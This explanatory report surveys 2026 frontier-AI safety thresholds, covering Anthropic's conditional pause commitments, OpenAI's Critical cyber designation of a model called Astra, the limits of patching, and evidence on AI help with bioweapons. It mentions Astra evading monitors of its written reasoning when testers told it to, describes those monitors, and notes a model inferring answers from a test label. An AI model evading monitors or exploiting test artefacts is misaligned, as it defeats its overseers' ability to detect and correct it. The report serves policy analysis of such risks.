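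Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new commitments depend partly on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a rival that lacks strong safety measures, the situation that prompted the rewrite. In that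 case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The commitments also don't require it to delay a model that crosses only a biological threshold.

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk are stricter than OpenAI's in some respects. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to maintain or improve its current protections against known biological weapons, while OpenAI's clause sets no such minimum.

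These policies support the criticism that thresholds weaken under competition, since Anthropic gives competition as its reason for dropping its earlier commitment. A conditional promise may still be more useful than an unconditional one that a company would abandon under competitive pressure. But it is useful only if someone can tell whether the conditions hold, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have the information to know.

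### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. Under version 2 of its framework, when a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

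On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

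OpenAI was already tightening security because of the attack on Hugging Face, which involved other models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Any system of red lines has this weakness, since a company that underestimates a model will also give it too few safeguards.

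| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused work that fell short of its new requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
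| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

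OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards for the public release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

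### Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction

OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements. On 18 August it reported that some Astra training and testing met them, while many other jobs were still paused. By then the company had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, so some development continued while it was still putting them in place.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards before the release. *Path to Astra* states that safeguards at this level must prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems through unknown flaws, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measures in detail and summarises a fuller internal report. Version 2 didn't require the company to publish a specification, so OpenAI can reasonably claim that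 it had specified safeguards for this model.

However, OpenAI appears not to have published a general Critical standard or a third version of the framework by December 2026. On 18 August it said that it would revise the framework. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said that a framework to codify them was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release.

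Outsiders would struggle to tell what a Critical standard adds to a High one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" because it required little more than safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, wording that could apply to any dangerous ability. OpenAI later used the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to justify releasing Astra.

Version 2 also leaves unclear when the instruction to halt development applies. It requires additional safeguards for models that are merely forecast to reach the Critical threshold, but has no equivalent wording for the halt. If the halt applies only once OpenAI designates a model as Critical, it never took effect, because by 1 September the company had already judged the safeguards sufficient. If it applies as soon as the company can't rule out Critical abilities, OpenAI should have stopped all development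 on 7 August until it had specified the safeguards.

OpenAI slowed down and spent a great deal on protection, so it largely served the rule's purpose. But the halt was meant to make the company work out what was safe enough before continuing, and OpenAI did some of this while continuing. It had also expected to update the framework first but did not.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

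At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. All of them work for or direct the company, which has something to lose by declaring that a threshold has been reached. A developer therefore has reasons to test less thoroughly, treat unclear results as reassuring, or delay a declaration until its safeguards are ready. Stricter consequences strengthen these incentives, so an instruction to halt could make a company slower to admit that it has reached the threshold. It helps if a company acts when it cannot rule out an ability, as OpenAI did on 7 August, because unclear results then lead to more caution.

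OpenAI's conduct only partly supports the charge. It designated Astra as Critical even though Irregular, an outside testing firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Later that month it held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But by the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, doing so was little sacrifice, since it released the model two days later.

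A company can also move a red line by changing its tests. OpenAI uses test scores, which it calls indicative thresholds, to decide whether a model meets a threshold described in words. With Astra, it introduced three new tests for Critical biological abilities and retired two older ones. In one new test, a model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI calls the figure preliminary and says it was difficult to choose. If the company raised it to 0.70, a model could be considerably more capable without reaching it, although the written threshold would be the same.

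Such changes are often justified. OpenAI retired one of the older tests partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software that only one answer in each set was correct. But outsiders need to know about changes to tests as well as policies to tell whether a threshold has moved.

Anthropic no longer tries to specify the tests in advance. Under its recommendations, a developer must make a strong argument that its models are safe, which leaves room for better methods. Because developers may disagree about what makes an argument good enough, the company thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, its own policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the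 Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

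## Cyberattack capability: whether patching makes it less dangerous

The danger from software flaws is the one most likely to shrink over time. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, a model's ability to find that flaw no longer helps an attacker. If defenders could fix every flaw that a given model can find, there would be much less reason to restrict that model, and a threshold set at its level of ability could rise.

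The events of 2026 tested this idea. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. By autumn, cheaper models that anyone can download had come close to the same level. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the same period.

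### How a patch removes a danger, and where it stalls

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being useful to an attacker. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, write a fix and publish it in an update. The owner of each affected machine then has to install the update. Patching has a great advantage over defences such as training staff to recognise scams, because one programmer's work can protect millions of machines.

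However, each stage of patching leaves some flaws unfixed, and these add up. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a program. If defenders report 80 of them, the maintainers fix 60 and a typical customer installs 45 of the fixes, an attacker with the model can still use 55 flaws against that customer, and may need only one.

Sometimes defenders have not looked for vulnerabilities. In November, Geller (2026) reported on a search of internet-connected devices in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. An attacker with a similar model could presumably have run the same search just as cheaply.

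A fix protects people only once it is installed. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's annual study of data breaches, puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. Manufacturers no longer issue updates for some old devices. Attackers can also use a published fix to build an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's, so users need to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw.

Many break-ins don't depend on a software flaw. In Verizon's study, only 31% of breaches began with one. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Software companies can't fix this with an update. Each organisation has to find its own exposed passwords, and its staff may soon expose new ones.

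### Giving defenders the model first

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. The project was meant to find flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Other developers caught up quickly. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models. Both models were closed, so the more important date for defenders is when attackers could get similar help without a developer's controls.

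That may have taken less than four months. In July, the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, in one of 10 attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

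Kimi K3 was much further behind the leading models at turning known flaws into working attacks. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Defenders therefore had more time to prepare for attacks on browser flaws than for attacks on weakly protected networks.

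What they did with the time is harder to establish. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study by the security firm VulnCheck, traced what had become of them by the middle of the year:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic claimed | 23,019 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 |
| Flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities | 126 |
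| Flaws that attackers had exploited, as far as anyone knew | 1 |

More than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy without any new publication. By November, a later VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports were probably recent. But if the count is even roughly right, finding flaws was no longer the slow step.

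OpenAI planned to give defenders fuller access to GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking, rather than earlier access. A programme called Daybreak Blue would extend the model's advanced abilities from the first few testers to more defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate security work more than it ultimately wanted. OpenAI's testing also helped defenders a little, because Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8 and the company began reporting them to the maintainers.

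Such programmes can help a hospital only indirectly. If a large software company fixes its product, the hospital benefits once it installs the update, but nobody has searched the hospital's own network for forgotten accounts. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants "important but insufficient on their own". They want AI-assisted testing for schools, power grids and small businesses too, and rewards for researchers who find flaws in products made outside the technology industry.

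### More flaws, more fixes

By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a speech that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, also patched over a thousand in October (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

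Most of the newly recorded flaws had probably been there for years, so these totals don't mean that software became twice as flawed. A recorded flaw is also closer to being fixed than one that nobody knows about.

Optimists often cite the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Garrity calculates this share by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be under attack by the number published in the same period. It peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and was still near 1.4% in November, according to Clubic. Flaws found by AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, as attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

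If the total number of flaws grows and attackers exploit a constant share of them, the number exploited still rises. If attackers exploited 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, they would be exploiting about 1,400. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, and Garrity counted 495 in the first half of 2026. If the November share was calculated in the same way as these counts, attackers began exploiting roughly 900 more between July and mid-November. This estimate relies on rounded figures, but it shows why a regulator should ask for the number of exploited flaws as well as the share. The share can also fall because researchers are recording more minor flaws that no attacker wants to use.

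Speed matters as well:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's publication to known attacks (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Exploited flaws already under attack by the day of publication (Garrity) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time to patch (Tenable) | 32 days | 43 days |

The typical organisation still patches before the typical attack begins, but its margin has shrunk from about 88 days to 37. These figures come from different datasets, so the margin is only approximate. It also doesn't protect organisations from the roughly one quarter of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal bodies to install the most urgent fixes within as little as three days.

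More encouragingly, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of the year, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI had been "real but modest", and that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. But the data ended in June, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

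### Attacks in the autumn

The NCSC's assessment changed within two months. In late September, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the record patching, and on 3 November British officials said they had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to software built for security testers, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with closed models bought from illegal resellers. These tools search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in the attacks and said good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks.

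That last finding supports both sides. Defences that work against this level of attack already exist, which can't be said of some biological threats. But the victims had not put them in place, and a preventable attack remains dangerous until organisations do.

Reported breaches also rose in Japan that autumn. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was more than seven times higher than in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it is impossible to tell how many from the count alone, and one breach at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many customers.

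Patching had its most public test that same month. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

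The PHP case is a good example of patching working under pressure. Defenders used AI to find the flaws first, and organisations with capable technical staff gained time by restricting access. Five days is too short to judge what happened to small websites whose owners rarely update them. Anyone who can read the published fix can still attack those sites, and reading a fix takes much less skill than finding the flaw.

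### A network built to resist

Good security practice did not stop the strongest models in test results that AISI published on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a specialist firm, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

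| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Public users of the released version would face its safeguards, and a real company might notice an intruder long before 15 hours.

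GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, one of the two models that marked the jump in April, yet it failed every time to break into a well-built network that nobody was actively defending. Defenders can apparently build a network that resists the AI abilities of early 2026, although Sol's successors, with the abilities of late 2026, broke into the same one. Most organisations don't have five months and specialist help to spend on building such a network.

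### Is the early-2026 level less dangerous now?

The level in question is roughly that of Mythos Preview in April. AISI judged that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. Epoch AI's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models puts this open-weight model at about the level they had reached in March or April. Many more people can therefore use something close to this ability than could in spring, and they can do so without a developer monitoring them.

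An optimist would say that defenders have moved further than attackers. Tens of thousands of flaws are now on record, and companies are fixing them in unprecedented numbers. Defenders also have better models than the ones that have spread. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. A software company that searches its code with Astra should find most of the flaws that an attacker could later find with a weaker model. On this view, the autumn's attacks are a temporary rush to exploit old flaws before they are fixed, much like what Kapoor and Narayanan recall from the early years of the internet.

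A pessimist would reply that fixing flaws and installing the fixes is harder than finding the flaws. Maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, customers take longer to install updates than they used to, and the weaknesses that attackers favour often have no update to install. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An automated defence that shuts down the wrong server harms its own organisation, whereas an attacker whose tool makes a mistake can usually try again.

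How the danger from the early-2026 level has changed since April probably depends on the target. It is plausibly less dangerous for browsers, phones and large cloud services, whose makers employ security teams and send out updates automatically. It is almost certainly more dangerous for a school or small business with old equipment and nobody in charge of security, because the number of capable attackers has grown while the defences have hardly changed. The reports from Britain and Japan suggest that the increase in danger outweighed the decrease in the autumn, but they are not conclusive, because some attackers bought access to closed models that may be well above the April level.

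The most direct test of whether patching has reduced the danger would be to repeat the original search. Anthropic could give the April version of Mythos Preview the current release of each program it searched in spring, with the same budget, and count the serious flaws it finds. If it finds few, patching has removed most of the serious flaws that a model of that ability can find. If it finds nearly as many as before, either the current releases don't yet include the fixes or programmers are adding new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

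That test covers published software but not the machines people use. VulnCheck already scans the internet for computers that are still vulnerable to exploited flaws. If it reported the share still vulnerable after 30 and 90 days, separately for hospitals, schools and manufacturers, regulators could see which sectors aren't installing updates. They would also need incident reports that record how each attacker got in (through a flaw with an available fix, an unknown flaw or a stolen password) and, where investigators can tell, which AI model the attacker used.

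AISI's simulated networks can't show whether patching makes a model's cyberattack capability less dangerous, because they stay the same from year to year. They measure how newer models improve against fixed defences. Testers could get closer to an answer by running the same early-2026 model each year, with permission, against copies of ordinary organisations' current networks.

The results may well differ between types of attack. If repeated searches found few flaws in major software but the same model kept breaking into copies of school and hospital networks, a regulator would have grounds to relax limits on searching code for flaws, but not on running an attack through someone else's network.

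## Biological capability: whether its danger ever falls

People who want permanent limits on AI help with biological weapons make four claims that are all at least partly true, but together they don't show that the danger never falls. They often start by pointing out that a software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for human immune systems. They also argue that countermeasures take months or years, that nobody can recall published knowledge, and that one successful attack could be catastrophic.

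### Four claims about biological danger

Vaccination is the closest thing the body has to a software patch, and it can work extremely well. But a vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones, and health workers have to give it to each person. The protection may fade, and every newborn starts without it. Respirators and air filters work outside the body and stop most airborne germs, including ones that nobody has identified.

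Delay is a serious problem because outbreaks grow exponentially. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days, but only about a thousand if other measures slow the doubling time to ten days. A slow countermeasure is therefore much more useful when something else has slowed the outbreak first.

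The claim about knowledge is the hardest to dispute. Nobody can withdraw a published genome or a downloaded model, so the number of people with access to a given kind of help rarely falls. But expected harm also depends on an attacker's chance of success and the harm from each success, and both can fall while the knowledge stays public.

The fourth claim applies mainly to contagious diseases. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of another event that size amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year. The size of this danger is a good reason to demand strong evidence before loosening a threshold, but even a very large danger can shrink.

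### How protection against smallpox faded

Biological danger can also grow while the weapon stays the same. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and other countries followed by the time the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. This was sensible, since the vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients and there was no longer a disease to prevent. But most people born since then have no immunity, and older people's immunity has weakened. If someone released the virus today, it would spread much more easily than in 1970.

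Mpox, a related and usually milder disease, gives some idea of the effect, because the smallpox vaccine also protects against it. Rimoin and colleagues (2010, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared infection rates in one part of the Democratic Republic of Congo in the 1980s and in 2006–07, and found a 20-fold rise, from 0.7 to 14.4 cases per 10,000 people. People vaccinated decades earlier still had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people. More contact with infected animals may explain some of the increase, but the loss of immunity probably explains much of it.

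Governments now rely on stockpiles instead. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but many countries have far less, and a stockpile helps only after someone has recognised an outbreak and delivered the doses. A regulator who had set a threshold for this danger in 1970 would have needed to tighten it over the following decades, even if no attacker had become more capable.

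### Four defences that could lower the danger

Faster vaccines would reduce the harm from an attack that succeeds. Developers can now use vaccine platforms, such as mRNA, that require them to change only the part specific to the new germ. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021.

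CEPI planned to spend $3.5 billion between 2022 and 2026, but by 2025 no developer had met the goal for a new disease. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. Vaccines can also take a long time to reach people after they are authorised. A year after Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

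Surveillance would shorten the delay before anyone responds. Wastewater can reveal infections in people who never see a doctor. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak four weeks earlier means responding when it is about a fiftieth of the size. By 2025, the American wastewater programme covered about 40% of the population. It cost about $125 million a year, and the White House proposed cutting that to $25 million. Most sites test only for listed germs. To find an engineered germ that nobody expects, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, and only small programmes did this regularly.

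Protective equipment would reduce infections from the first day, before anyone has identified the germ. A disposable N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles and costs about a dollar. A reusable one costs perhaps $30 and lasts for years, so supplying 50 million essential workers would cost around $1.5 billion. In early 2020, the US stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The government had distributed 85 million during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them.

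Cleaner indoor air would also reduce infections, without people having to remember to wear anything. In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of virus is roughly inversely proportional to how fast ventilation or filters remove it, so going from two air changes an hour to six would cut it by about two-thirds. American health officials have recommended at least five since 2023, but few buildings have to comply. In 2020, GAO estimated that 41% of school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. A portable classroom filter costs a few hundred dollars, far less than rebuilding a ventilation system. Cleaner air also prevents flu and colds every winter, which gives schools a reason to maintain it even if no attack comes.

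These defences work best in combination. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If respirators halve transmission and cleaner air cuts the rest by a third, each person infects only one other, and the outbreak stops growing. A little more protection would make it shrink. Without the cleaner air, each person would infect 1.5 others, and the outbreak would still grow exponentially, though more slowly. Half-built defences may therefore provide much less than half the benefit of complete ones.

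### A trial with 153 novices

How much AI adds to the danger depends on whether it helps people do the laboratory work. The largest test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. All the participants could use the internet, but only half could use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers. The researchers consulted one of their funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but it had no authority over the design.

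The participants attempted five tasks that model steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The main question was how many would complete all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
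| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

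The trial showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect on novices in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a doubling of their chance of success.

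The trial also can't show what later models do. Most of the models in it were more than a year old by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for leading models. The results also don't apply to experts, who ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could make a weapon.

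### Planning improves more than laboratory work

Earlier trials were smaller and mostly tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of them, including these:

| Year | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams planned attacks, with or without an AI model | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | 30 experts in three groups, some using Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
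| 2025 | 8 people did laboratory work, some using Claude | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | Controlled trial of two Claude 4 models | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| 2026 | 57 novices did computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The last trial used models of about the same generation as Hong and colleagues did, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so the use of older models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer work than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices.

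However, trained people don't always benefit from using a model. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a new kind of threat before a report on it became public. Those using an earlier Claude model did not do significantly better than those using web search, but the Claude group had only ten people.

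Newer models appear to give more help with planning. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes a trial in which people writing a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.5 with the older Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet.

The most recent trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compared the company's own model, Beam, with Kimi K3. Twenty participants used one or the other to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help a great deal. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, which should be more informative.

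### The argument that skill is the real barrier

Sceptics say would-be attackers have rarely lacked information. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from their history that state and terrorist programmes depended on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside someone who has it, and on organisations that let people share it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and university-trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed.

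The 2025 trial partly supports this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

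But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a teacher, though this was supposed to be a good example of a skill that needs one. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert at writing code for laboratory robots. The agents also did better at two other computer-based tasks, including evading DNA-order screening.

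Skill is even less of a barrier to people who already have it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. States also have skilled people, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

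If the sceptics are right, AI help is less dangerous than many people feared, and a threshold might reasonably be higher today. But that wouldn't mean the danger falls with time. Nobody maintains the difficulty of laboratory work as a defence, and the work is likely to get easier as robots and teaching tools improve.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI place their models

Both companies apply stronger biological safeguards without proof that their models need them. In 2025, OpenAI treated *ChatGPT agent*, a model that can use a computer, as having reached its High threshold for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional mark on its protein test for Critical biological ability.

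Anthropic likewise treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, though it says it is hard to be sure. Its harder decisions are about the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

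For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same decision because the model had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that only experts catch. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. But in another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. If AI made up for the microbiologists' lack of specialist knowledge, it may also do so for people working on a harmful project.

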